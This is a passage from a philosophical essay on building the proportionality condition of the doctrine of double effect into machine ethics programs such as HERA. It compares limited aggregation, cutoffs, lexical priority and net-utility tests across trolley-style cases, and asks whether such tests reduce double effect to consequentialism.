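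Scanlon does let numbers decide between equally serious complaints. If one person faces death on one side and two on the other, ignoring the second of the two would give that person's claim less weight than everyone else's. A program could apply this by starting with the most serious complaints on each side, cancelling them one for one, and deciding for the side that has some left. This rule permits Diversion, Narrow margin and Push, and forbids the other three cases.

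It also forbids Limbs no matter how many limbs are at stake. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* describes how this seems to force opponents of adding to deny that we should ever help a larger group whose claims are serious but weaker than a smaller group's.

### Limited aggregation as an algorithm

Limited aggregation allows claims of different people to be added up in some cases but not others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, adds up claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim they compete with.

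A double-effect reasoner could use the principle as its proportionality condition. With a cutoff of 0.1, it would work as follows:

1. For each person the action affects, record how much they gain or lose compared with refraining.
2. Find the largest single gain and the largest single loss.
3. Drop every gain smaller than 0.1 of the largest loss, and every loss smaller than 0.1 of the largest gain.
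4. Add up what remains. The action passes if the gains exceed the losses.

In Headaches, each gain is 0.001 and the largest loss is 1, so the program drops all 3,000 gains and the action fails by 0 to 1. In Limbs, each gain of 0.4 is above the cutoff, so the action passes by 1.2 to 1. The other four cases involve only lives, so the program drops nothing and gives the same verdicts as the net-utility test. The program therefore differs from that test only in Headaches, where many people think the test gives the wrong verdict.

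Unlike Hurka's filter, the algorithm also removes trivial harms, so 3,000 headaches would not stop it from permitting a rescue that saves a life.

*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) describes Voorhoeve's own, more complicated version, in which a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A program that followed this version would have to compare people's levels of welfare as well as their gains and losses.

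A cutoff would also need a justification. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that a claim counts if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it before the strongest competing claim. We might sympathise with someone who would rather keep his legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would rather avoid a headache. This explains why there is a cutoff but not why it should be at 0.1, and the exact position can matter a great deal. With the cutoff at 0.1, eleven injuries each worth 0.1 of a death would outweigh one death, but no number of injuries worth 0.099 would.

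The debate about limited aggregation is mostly about whom to rescue, and Tomlin warns that its conclusions may not apply to killing. Someone who thinks we should save many people rather than one could still deny that we may kill one to save many. Passing the algorithm might therefore be necessary but not sufficient to justify a harmful side effect.

### Tomlin's objection

Voorhoeve's examples have one kind of claim on each side. Real actions usually have several kinds, and Tomlin shows that limited aggregation then becomes ambiguous. The program could compare each claim with the strongest claim on the opposing side, as the algorithm above does, or with the strongest claim overall.

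His examples use death, severe impairment and mild impairment, but lost limbs and broken wrists fit the values used here. Suppose a broken wrist counts as 0.05 of a life. That is less than a tenth of a life, so it does not count against a death, but more than a tenth of the value of a limb, so it counts against a lost limb.

| Benefits | Harms | Compared with opposing side | Compared with strongest overall |
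|---|---|---|---|
| 3 limbs saved | 1 death | 1.2 to 1, passes | 1.2 to 1, passes |
| 3 limbs and a billion wrists saved | 1 death, 5 broken wrists | 1.2 to 1.25, fails | 1.2 to 1, passes |
| 100 wrists saved | 10 limbs lost | 5 to 4, passes | 5 to 4, passes |
| 100 wrists and 1 life saved | 10 limbs lost | 6 to 4, passes | 1 to 4, fails |

The first row is Limbs. The second row adds five broken wrists to the harms and a billion spared wrists to the benefits, which makes the action impermissible on the first reading. The five wrists count because the strongest competing claim is to a limb, whereas the billion don't count because they compete with a claim to a life. Tomlin objects that this gives equal claims unequal weight. Even without that objection, few people would accept the verdict.

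The second reading avoids this problem but creates another. In the third row, saving 100 wrists outweighs the loss of ten limbs. The fourth row adds a life to the benefits, which raises the cutoff and removes the wrists from the total. Saving an extra life therefore makes a permissible action impermissible. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew heading for the larger group who speed up when they learn that someone there is also dying, only for their ethics adviser to radio them to turn around.

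Tomlin tries two repairs. Under the first, if a claim of a given strength counts anywhere, all claims at least that strong count too. Suppose an action would spare 100 people a broken wrist but kill one person. The program ignores the wrists and forbids the action. If the action would also break a bystander's wrist, that injury counts because it is weighed only against other broken wrists, so the 100 wrists count too. With a broken wrist weighted at 0.05 of a death, the benefits now outweigh the harms by 5 to 1.05, and the program permits the action because it does more harm. Under the second repair, a claim that is irrelevant in one place is irrelevant everywhere, which can again make saving an extra life count against a rescue. Tomlin fears that no rule for choosing the comparison can both treat equal claims equally and ensure that adding a claim to one side never weakens that side.

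An older objection from Alastair Norcross concerns choices between three groups. Three limbs outweigh a life, 25 wrists outweigh three limbs by 1.25 to 1.2, and a life outweighs any number of wrists, so the preferences are circular. Tomlin thinks defenders have answered this convincingly by arguing that the presence of a dying person changes what it would be disrespectful to do, so the three choices are not really comparable. That reply does not help with the wrists in the table, where the same person faces death before and after the change. Mixed claims are also the bigger problem for a double-effect reasoner, because it compares acting with refraining and most actions affect people in different ways.

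### Replies and their costs

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, respond by making the threshold independent of the competing claims. A claim is above the threshold if it concerns something people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as relationships, knowledge and play. Deaths, lost limbs and even lost fingers are above it, while liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below. Claims above the threshold all count against one another, but claims below it never count against those above. With this threshold, the program would accept Limbs, and would reject Headaches if the headaches had no serious cause.

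Because adding one claim never changes the status of another, Tomlin's examples are no longer a problem. But the designer must decide whether broken wrists fall above or below the threshold. If they are above it, 21 of them outweigh a death, and if they are below it, no number of them outweighs the loss of a single limb. Limited aggregation was attractive partly because it avoided both results.

Liao and Lim also prefer a version that permits satisfying either side when all the claims are below the threshold. A double-effect reasoner using this version could permit an action that gives 3,000 people a hangover to spare one person a graze. Liao and Lim mention other options, and adding up the minor claims among themselves seems the obvious one here.

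Cutoffs of any kind also have difficulty with risk. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, considers a rule under which an action's benefits can justify it only if the bystander's risk of death stays below 20%. The rule permits raising that risk from zero to 19% to increase five people's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, but forbids raising it from 19.9% to 20.01% to increase their chance from 1% to 99%. The forbidden action would save 4.9 lives on average, compared with 0.5 for the permitted one, and would add far less risk.

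A relative cutoff has a similar problem if the program measures claims by expected loss. In the earlier example of a factory whose emissions give each of a thousand people a 4% chance of dying, each person's claim is 0.04. All thousand claims fall below the cutoff when compared with the certain death of one person, although about 40 people will die. Tomlin reports that Michael Otsuka welcomes this sort of result, at least when many people face a low risk of death and one faces certain serious harm. Such a result is hard to accept in a test of proportion, and a program could avoid it by measuring the claims of the people who will die, even though nobody yet knows who they are.

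Other replies still compare claims, but more locally. Victor Tadros holds that a claim too weak to count against one claim may still count against another in the same choice, though Liao and Lim note that Joe Horton finds difficulties with this view. Van Gils answers Tomlin with a procedure called sequential claims-matching. Matching seems promising for the second row of the table, where one could set the three limbs against the death and the billion wrists against the five, and both comparisons favour acting. A programmer would still need rules for which claims to match first and what to do with a claim that is only partly outweighed. Van Gils also discusses these two ambiguities.

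Sakamoto's results suggest that every view about adding harms and benefits has some drawback. He proves that no consistent ranking of outcomes can meet all three of the following requirements. The first is that a large gain to a badly off person outweighs tiny losses to any number of well-off people. The second is that a small loss to one person is outweighed by larger gains for some fixed number of others. The third is that an outcome that is better for everyone ranks higher.

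A simplified version of his proof shows what could happen to a program that used the 0.1 cutoff. The example has four badly off people and 144 well-off ones. Four actions each give a different badly off person 11 units of welfare and take 1 from every well-off person. Since 1 is less than a tenth of 11, the program ignores the losses and permits all four. Another 48 actions each take 1 from a badly off person and give 3 to each of three well-off people. The program permits these too, because the total gain is 9 and the loss is 1. If these 48 actions are spread evenly, each badly off person loses 12 and each well-off person gains 3. After all 52 permitted actions, each badly off person has a net change of 11 − 12 = −1 and each well-off person has one of −4 + 3 = −1, so all 148 people are worse off.

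The net-utility test would have rejected the first action, which has a total of 11 − 144 = −133. No series of actions that each raise total welfare can leave everyone worse off, and this is probably the best argument for adding without a cutoff. A defender of limited aggregation can have the program evaluate the whole series at once, but only if the program can predict the later actions.

Sakamoto finds that the conflict disappears if small losses must give way only when a large enough *proportion* of the population gains. But given other standard requirements, the ranking may then change when everyone in the example is duplicated. The population also includes people whom the action does not affect, so a modeller could change whether the rule applied by adding many unaffected bystanders.

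### Where programs make the choice

Programmers have to settle these questions even if they never discuss them. Berreby and colleagues settle them with the group weights in their formula, which have the same role as Harsanyi's missing weights. They suggest, for example, that harming healthy people may matter more than harming declining patients. If children have a weight of 2 and adults a weight of 1, an action that saves two children and kills three adults has a total of 4 − 3 = 1 and passes. The weight might mean that a child loses more by dying, or that the same loss matters more when a child suffers it. These are different moral claims, and a reader can't tell from the number which one the modeller meant.

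Bonnemains and colleagues assume that any human life is perfectly equal to any other. In a footnote they call this a strong assumption, which they make to avoid the ethical problems of comparing the value of lives. Yet when they discuss their version of Push, they allow that people might judge it differently if they knew more about the man on the bridge and the five on the track. Equal weights are easier to defend than unequal ones, but they are still a choice about how to compare people. Even if two people's lives count equally, the same injury may harm them unequally, as a pianist may lose much more than someone else by losing a finger.

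The comparison is harder to find in HERA because its models record what happens but not whom it happens to. Lindner and colleagues note that this lack of explicit agents matters for any principle that depends on whether the people an action harms also receive some compensating benefit. Suppose an operation causes 6 units of pain and relieves 10. The net benefit is 4 whether one patient has both the pain and the relief or one patient suffers so that another can recover. Many people would readily accept the operation in the first case but would want to know more in the second.

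The omission also prevents HERA from applying limited aggregation. If the modeller enters "3,000 people are spared a headache" as one fact worth 3, the cutoff treats it as a single claim three times as strong as a death, and Headaches passes. The program would need a separate entry for each person, or at least the size of each person's gain and the number of people who receive it.

### Harm to the agent

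One double-effect program distinguishes between people, but only between the agent and everyone else. The ordinary means condition forbids an agent to sacrifice itself, which is why Bonnemains and colleagues' drone may not block the missile. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) summarise a version of the doctrine, developed earlier with Rikhiya Ghosh, that allows self-sacrifice. This version keeps the means condition but lets an agent use bad effects as a means if it knows that they are confined to itself.

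Suppose the bystander in Push jumps in front of the trolley instead of pushing someone else. Her death is the means of saving the five, but she is the only person harmed, so the exception applies. Pushing another person remains forbidden, although one person dies and five are saved in both cases.

The exception depends on what philosophers call *de se* belief, or belief about oneself as oneself. A robot might correctly believe that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7, and so without knowing that it will be destroyed itself. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore use a logic that can distinguish the robot's belief about unit 7 from a belief about itself as itself.

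The proportionality condition has no such exception. The agent must still believe that the action's net utility exceeds the margin γ, and the agent's own loss counts in full. If the bystander jumps to save five people, the total is 5 − 1 = 4 and the action passes. If she jumps to save one, the total is 1 − 1 = 0 and it fails. A soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save a single comrade would therefore violate the doctrine, although many people would admire him. A designer who wanted to permit this could let agents give their own losses less weight, or none, when they choose to bear them.

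The exception is also ambiguous when an action harms both the agent and others. Blocking the missile destroys the drone but also leaves the factory under threat. If *all* the bad effects must fall on the agent, the exception does not apply and the drone still may not block the missile. If only the harm that serves as the means must fall on the agent, blocking the missile satisfies the means condition, and the threat to the factory is assessed under the proportionality condition.

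The exception does not cover volunteers either. If the person on the bridge asks the bystander to push him, the harm still falls on someone other than the agent, so the program forbids the push. A model based on consent would treat him the same way as the bystander who jumps, but it would have to record what each person had agreed to.

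## Whether a weighing test makes double effect a form of consequentialism

A bystander who turns the trolley in Diversion meets three of Mangan's four conditions. Turning a trolley is not wrong in itself, she intends only to save the five, and the death on the side track does not help save them. Whether she may act therefore depends only on the proportionality condition. The same is true whenever an agent performs a neutral act with a good intention and causes harm only as a side effect, as in five of the six cases. If a program applies the net-utility test, its verdict in all five depends on a sum that a consequentialist could calculate without the doctrine.

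Berreby and colleagues accept the comparison, describing Mangan's fourth condition as "equivalent to the consequentialist Principle of Benefits Vs. Costs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect reports a related complaint from critics of the doctrine. They find the proportionality condition very vague, and they argue that once someone spells out a principle that explains why a particular harm is permissible, that principle alone justifies the harm. In these five cases, the principle would be the sum.

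The charge of consequentialism applies only to some actions, but probably to most of those a machine will have to evaluate. A delivery robot seldom has reason to injure someone as a means to an end, but almost every trip carries some risk of a harmful side effect.

### The veto on harmful means

The obvious reply is that double effect and utilitarianism disagree about Push. In Lindner and colleagues' version of the case, written for their planning program, pushing the man gives a total of 4 and refraining gives −4, so the utilitarian principle requires the push. The double-effect principle forbids it for two reasons: the death is a means to saving the five, and the modeller has marked pushing itself as bad, with a value of −1. The program does not count that −1 in the total, because it adds up only the values of facts in the final state. The −1 works as a prohibition, and −1,000 would have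 the same effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not mark pushing as forbidden, so in their simulation the means condition alone rules it out.

Both programs would forbid the push however high the total, even if it saved five million people and the total were 4,999,999. Under a version like Quinn's, which requires more benefit when the harm is a means but doesn't rule the act out, a large enough rescue would make the push permissible. A double-effect reasoner is therefore not a utilitarian program, but this doesn't answer the charge about the other five cases.

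A defender can say that using sums for some choices does not make anyone a consequentialist. Someone who would never break a promise to produce a better outcome may still save the larger group when choosing between two rescues that break no promises. This is a fair point, but it assumes that sums may settle whether to kill a bystander as a side effect. The Headaches case makes that hard to believe, because the death there does not violate the means condition, so a program with the net-utility test permits it.

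The veto also depends on telling means from side effects without first deciding whether the act is wrong. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people do not always manage this, because they are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people might say that this agent intended the workman's death but call the death in Diversion a side effect, even though the two deaths come about in the same way. If they do, the triviality of the benefit has influenced how they classify the harm, and they have unknowingly made a judgement of proportion while applying the means condition.

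HERA's but-for test is less open to this bias. If the trolley were turned, the flower would survive whether or not the workman died, so his death is not a means to saving it. The program would classify the deaths in the same way, and the proportionality condition would have to forbid killing a man for a flower.

### What intentions add

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think the doctrine differs from act utilitarianism because it treats intentions as important in themselves. Suppose the bystander in Diversion turns the trolley because she hates the man on the side track. One person still dies and five still live, but the doctrine forbids her to act because she intends the bad effect.

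If the only bystander at the switch has a bad motive, the intention condition forbids her to turn it, and five people die if she obeys. Scanlon, among others, holds that intentions bear on how well an agent deliberated, not on whether the act was permissible. If he is right, the intention condition evaluates the bystander rather than the turning of the switch, so a program that only has to choose an action could do without it. The doctrine would then differ from consequentialism in one fewer way.

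Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose a condition missing from Mangan's list. If an action has bad effects, the agent must prefer not to be in a situation that calls for it. They leave this condition out of their program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different. The condition would exclude someone who welcomed the chance to kill, but it would not separate the doctrine from utilitarianism, since a utilitarian would also prefer that the trolley had not run away.

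The intention condition constrains a machine only if its designer gives it goals distinct from its utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that nobody can verify compliance with the doctrine in a system that reveals only its actions, because a checker needs to know the system's intentions and prohibitions. A planner's explicit goal supplies the intentions, but a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions under uncertainty, has no goal except to maximise reward, so they suggest adding specific goal states. Without such states, the machine aims at much the same total that the proportionality condition checks, and the intention condition rules out little more.

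### Permitted, required and best

Act utilitarianism requires the bystander in Diversion to turn the trolley, whereas Mangan's doctrine only permits it. This difference can disappear in a program. In HERA's planning version, refraining leaves a total of −4 and so fails the proportionality condition. Turning the trolley is then the only acceptable option, which in effect makes it required. In Push, neither pushing nor refraining is acceptable under the program.

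Measuring totals from a baseline of inaction does not fully solve this, because refraining then has a total of exactly zero. That total would pass the test in Berreby and colleagues' program but fail the one in HERA, which requires more than zero. A designer could instead apply the test only to positive actions and treat refraining as permissible unless some other duty forbids it.

The doctrine can also permit an action when a better one is available. Among Berreby and colleagues' three treatments, double effect permits Beta, with a total of 5, while act utilitarianism forbids it because Gamma has a total of 20. The disagreement comes from the means condition, which rules Gamma out for using the organs of patients it kills, and not from a difference over whether one must maximise. Without Gamma, act utilitarianism would permit Beta too.

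In the version based on the right to life, double effect and act utilitarianism have a real disagreement about maximising. The totals are 60 for Alpha and 50 for Beta, and double effect permits both, while act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. These totals wrongly count the survival of patients the treatment did not affect as a benefit, but any two different positive totals would produce the same disagreement. Berreby and colleagues explain that some moral rules compare each action with its alternatives, while others, including double effect, evaluate each action by itself.

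Whether this is a merit depends on who would bear the burden of the better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a person in moderate pain who owns two painkilling tablets and needs both, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Utilitarianism requires the owner to give the tablets away, but most people think he may keep them. If each person's relief is worth 1, taking both tablets totals 1. The strangers' pain does not count against him because it would have continued if he had left the tablets in the bottle. Giving the tablets away totals 2, and the net-utility test permits either choice.

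The same test lets a bystander with two side tracks kill four people instead of one, even though the better option would require no sacrifice from her. A threshold of zero cannot distinguish this case from the tablets case because it ignores the alternatives and who would have to make sacrifices for them.

A least-harm requirement forbids choosing the track with four people but lets the owner keep his tablets, because keeping them and giving them away achieve different goods. A designer could go further and require the action with the highest total among those that meet the other conditions. The owner would then have to give up his tablets, and the program would be utilitarian except that the other conditions would still rule out some actions.

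The doctrine can allow this freedom and still be consequentialist in a broad sense. The entry on consequentializing describes a theory called Schefflerian utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes in two ways. The first ranking adds up everyone's utility except the agent's, and the second includes the agent's utility multiplied by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative does better on both rankings. Giving the tablets away scores higher on the first, 2 to 0, and keeping them scores higher on the second, 10 to 2, so the owner may do either.

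### Building the doctrine into the outcomes

Schefflerian utilitarianism is an example of consequentializing, which means reproducing the verdicts of a non-consequentialist theory by choosing a suitable ranking of outcomes. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the basic method from James Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993), which is to count whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory as part of the action's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome in the consequentialist version. If the prohibition is absolute, avoiding that outcome gets lexical priority over everything else.

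The method works quite well on double effect. Suppose the first entry of a vector records, as a negative number, how many people the agent harms as a means, and the second records the net utility compared with refraining. Push is then (−1, 4) and refraining is (0, 0). The first entry takes priority, so refraining ranks higher. Turning the trolley in Diversion is (0, 4), which ranks above refraining. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a similar treatment of lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. A vector works better than infinite disvalue, which would make two lies no worse than one.

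A consequentialist who always chose the highest vector would have to turn the trolley in Diversion. To make turning it optional, we can borrow the idea of two rankings and add one that prefers outcomes in which the agent causes less harm. An act is permissible unless an alternative is better on both:

- In Diversion, turning the trolley is better on the first ranking and refraining is better on the second, so both are permissible.
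- In Push, refraining is better on both, so the push is forbidden.
- In Reversed numbers, refraining has the higher total and causes less harm, so killing the five is forbidden.
- With two side tracks, turning the trolley onto the one person beats turning it onto the four on both rankings, so the worse track is forbidden.

The pair of rankings gives the same verdicts as double effect with a net-utility test in all six cases, and it also includes a least-harm requirement.

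The first entry must cover only the agent's own acts. Suppose someone else will push two people in front of trolleys unless you push one. If the ranking counted everyone's pushes, you should push, because one push is fewer than two, but the means condition forbids it. Philosophers who consequentialize theories usually accept rankings that differ between agents. They may say, for example, that each agent is specially responsible for her own acts and so should prefer an outcome in which others do wrong to one in which she does.

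Brown defines consequentialism by a complete ordering of outcomes from better to worse, which doesn't require measuring them on a numerical scale. Consequentialism can also include strict priorities. John Stuart Mill, one of the founders of utilitarianism, held in 1861 that no quantity of bodily pleasure could be as good as a sufficient quantity of higher, intellectual pleasure. Replacing HERA's utilities with ranks or levels can therefore change which outcomes count as better, but it does not by itself make the proportionality condition less consequentialist.

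### The limits of consequentializing

Brown argues that some theories resist this treatment. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ordering of possible worlds such that an act is right whenever no available alternative leads to a better world, and wrong otherwise. He proves that this is equivalent to three requirements:

- **Agent neutrality:** any two agents who face the same set of possible outcomes may choose the same ones.
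- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the second is never right in any situation where the first is available.

Double effect violates agent neutrality because of its means condition. In the example of the three pushes, you are not allowed to bring about the outcome in which you push one person, although the other agent would do less wrong by bringing about that outcome than by pushing two. Brown considers rankings that differ between agents but does not think they save the consequentialist's claim. Nobody has to choose between an outcome from your point of view and an outcome from mine, so we could rank the two in any way without changing what either of us should do. Many rankings would then fit the theory equally well, and none would be *the* good that everyone ought to maximise.

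Some of the programs violate the other requirements. HERA's planning version creates a dilemma by rejecting both options in Push. HERA's Pareto principle, one of those Lindner and colleagues list for their robot, resembles a rule that Brown invented to illustrate a failure of dominance. Suppose one option gives Ann 2 units of welfare, another gives her 1, and a third gives Ben 1. A Pareto rule forbids giving Ann 1, because she could have 2, but permits helping Ben. If the first option is unavailable, the rule permits giving Ann 1, even though helping Ben is still possible.

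The net-utility test also violates dominance if it measures gains relative to doing nothing. Suppose ten patients would survive with drug X and five with drug Y. If seven would survive without treatment, X passes and Y fails. If only two would survive without treatment, Y also passes, even though X is still available. A program that used this test would not be consequentialist by Brown's definition, even if it had no means condition.

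Anyone who objects to the verdict in Headaches can still object to the net-utility test, because it depends only on how much people gain and lose. Brown admits that philosophers use the word "consequentialism" in several ways, and says that his definition is meant to make consequentializing as easy as possible within the idea of maximising the good. That definition is too narrow to settle the critics' objection, which is that under the test, nothing matters about a side effect except its size. A rule can have that feature whether or not it maximises anything.

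### Same verdicts, different reasons

Suppose a consequentialist reproduced every verdict of double effect. Dreier has argued that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are the same theory in different notation, just as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature. Opponents reply that a moral theory should also explain its verdicts. W. D. Ross, for example, held that if broken promises are bad, this is only because breaking them is wrong. Likewise, a ranking that places Push below refraining only because the means condition forbids pushing cannot explain why pushing is wrong.

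Reproducing double effect's verdicts in a consequentialist theory also proves little, because such matches are easy to construct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure over pain. If matching verdicts made double effect a form of consequentialism, they would make utilitarianism a form of Kant's ethics.

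Moschella (*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, 2023) argues that recent critics misunderstand the doctrine because they overlook the natural law theory behind it. That theory can supply a reason for the means condition that does not depend on ranking outcomes. A program that adopts the four conditions and tests the last one, proportionality, by summing goods and harms omits that theory.

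Programmers may still have a practical reason to consequentialize. The philosopher Seth Lazar does so to apply decision theory, which ranks options by their possible outcomes, to moral constraints when information is imperfect. This could help with double-effect programs that cannot handle uncertainty. But the translation hides the original reasons. HERA can report that an action is impermissible because it uses a bad means, whereas a program that only compared vectors would report only that refraining ranks higher. To recover the reason, its designer would have to label the entries and track which one determined the ranking.

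### Six cases under six tests

The next table shows how changing the proportionality condition affects the verdicts. Each cell gives the verdict on proportionality, then the doctrine's overall verdict. In every case, the action is neutral and the agent intends only the good effect. EachForOne uses one fact per person, lexical priority ranks life above limbs and limbs above freedom from headaches, and limited aggregation uses a cutoff of 0.1.

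| Case | Net utility | Margin of 0.5 | Ratio of 2 | EachForOne | Lexical priority of life | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | pass / permit | pass / permit | pass / permit | pass / permit | pass / permit | pass / permit |
| Narrow margin | pass / permit | pass / permit | fail / forbid | pass / permit | pass / permit | pass / permit |
| Headaches | pass / permit | pass / permit | pass / permit | fail / forbid | fail / forbid | fail / forbid |
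| Limbs | pass / permit | fail / forbid | fail / forbid | fail / forbid | fail / forbid | pass / permit |
| Reversed numbers | fail / forbid | fail / forbid | fail / forbid | pass / permit | fail / forbid | fail / forbid |
| Push | pass / forbid | pass / forbid | pass / forbid | pass / forbid | pass / forbid | pass / forbid |

In the five cases where the harm is a side effect, the overall verdict matches the proportionality verdict under all six tests. Changing the test can change what the doctrine permits in these cases, but whichever test is used determines the verdict by itself. In Push, the means condition reverses the proportionality verdict under every test.

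The margin changes only the verdict in Limbs, and a consequentialist could get the same result by valuing a limb at 0.3 of a life instead of 0.4. Lexical priority also rejects Headaches, but a consequentialist who ranked life above all lesser goods would reach the same verdicts on all five side-effect cases.

The ratio test differs more deeply from consequentialism. In Narrow margin, four people die if the agent acts and five die if she does not, so any ranking that counts deaths equally, whoever causes them, favours acting. The ratio test forbids acting because it gives extra weight to deaths the agent causes. The test therefore treats side effects in a non-consequentialist way, which should not happen according to the collapse argument. Following the test in this case results in one more death, and the test still permits killing someone to prevent 3,000 headaches.

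Limited aggregation gives the most intuitive verdicts on these cases. A single ranking could reproduce those verdicts by adding lives and limbs together and placing both above headaches. But it could not reproduce the method in general, because the method can rank options in a circle, as in Norcross's choice between a life, limbs and wrists. Someone who could save only one of those three groups would either face a dilemma or violate dominance. Limited aggregation therefore avoids being consequentialist in Brown's sense only by giving up consistency.

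EachForOne is the only one of the six tests that permits killing five people to save one. This verdict is the furthest from utilitarianism in the table and the hardest to defend, so distance from consequentialism is not a merit in itself.

The tests also cannot detect a bad motive or a harmful means. If the bystander in Diversion acted out of hatred for the man on the side track, her action would still pass all six tests, and only the intention condition could forbid it. If a modeller mistakenly recorded the death in Push as a side effect, the program would permit the push under all six.
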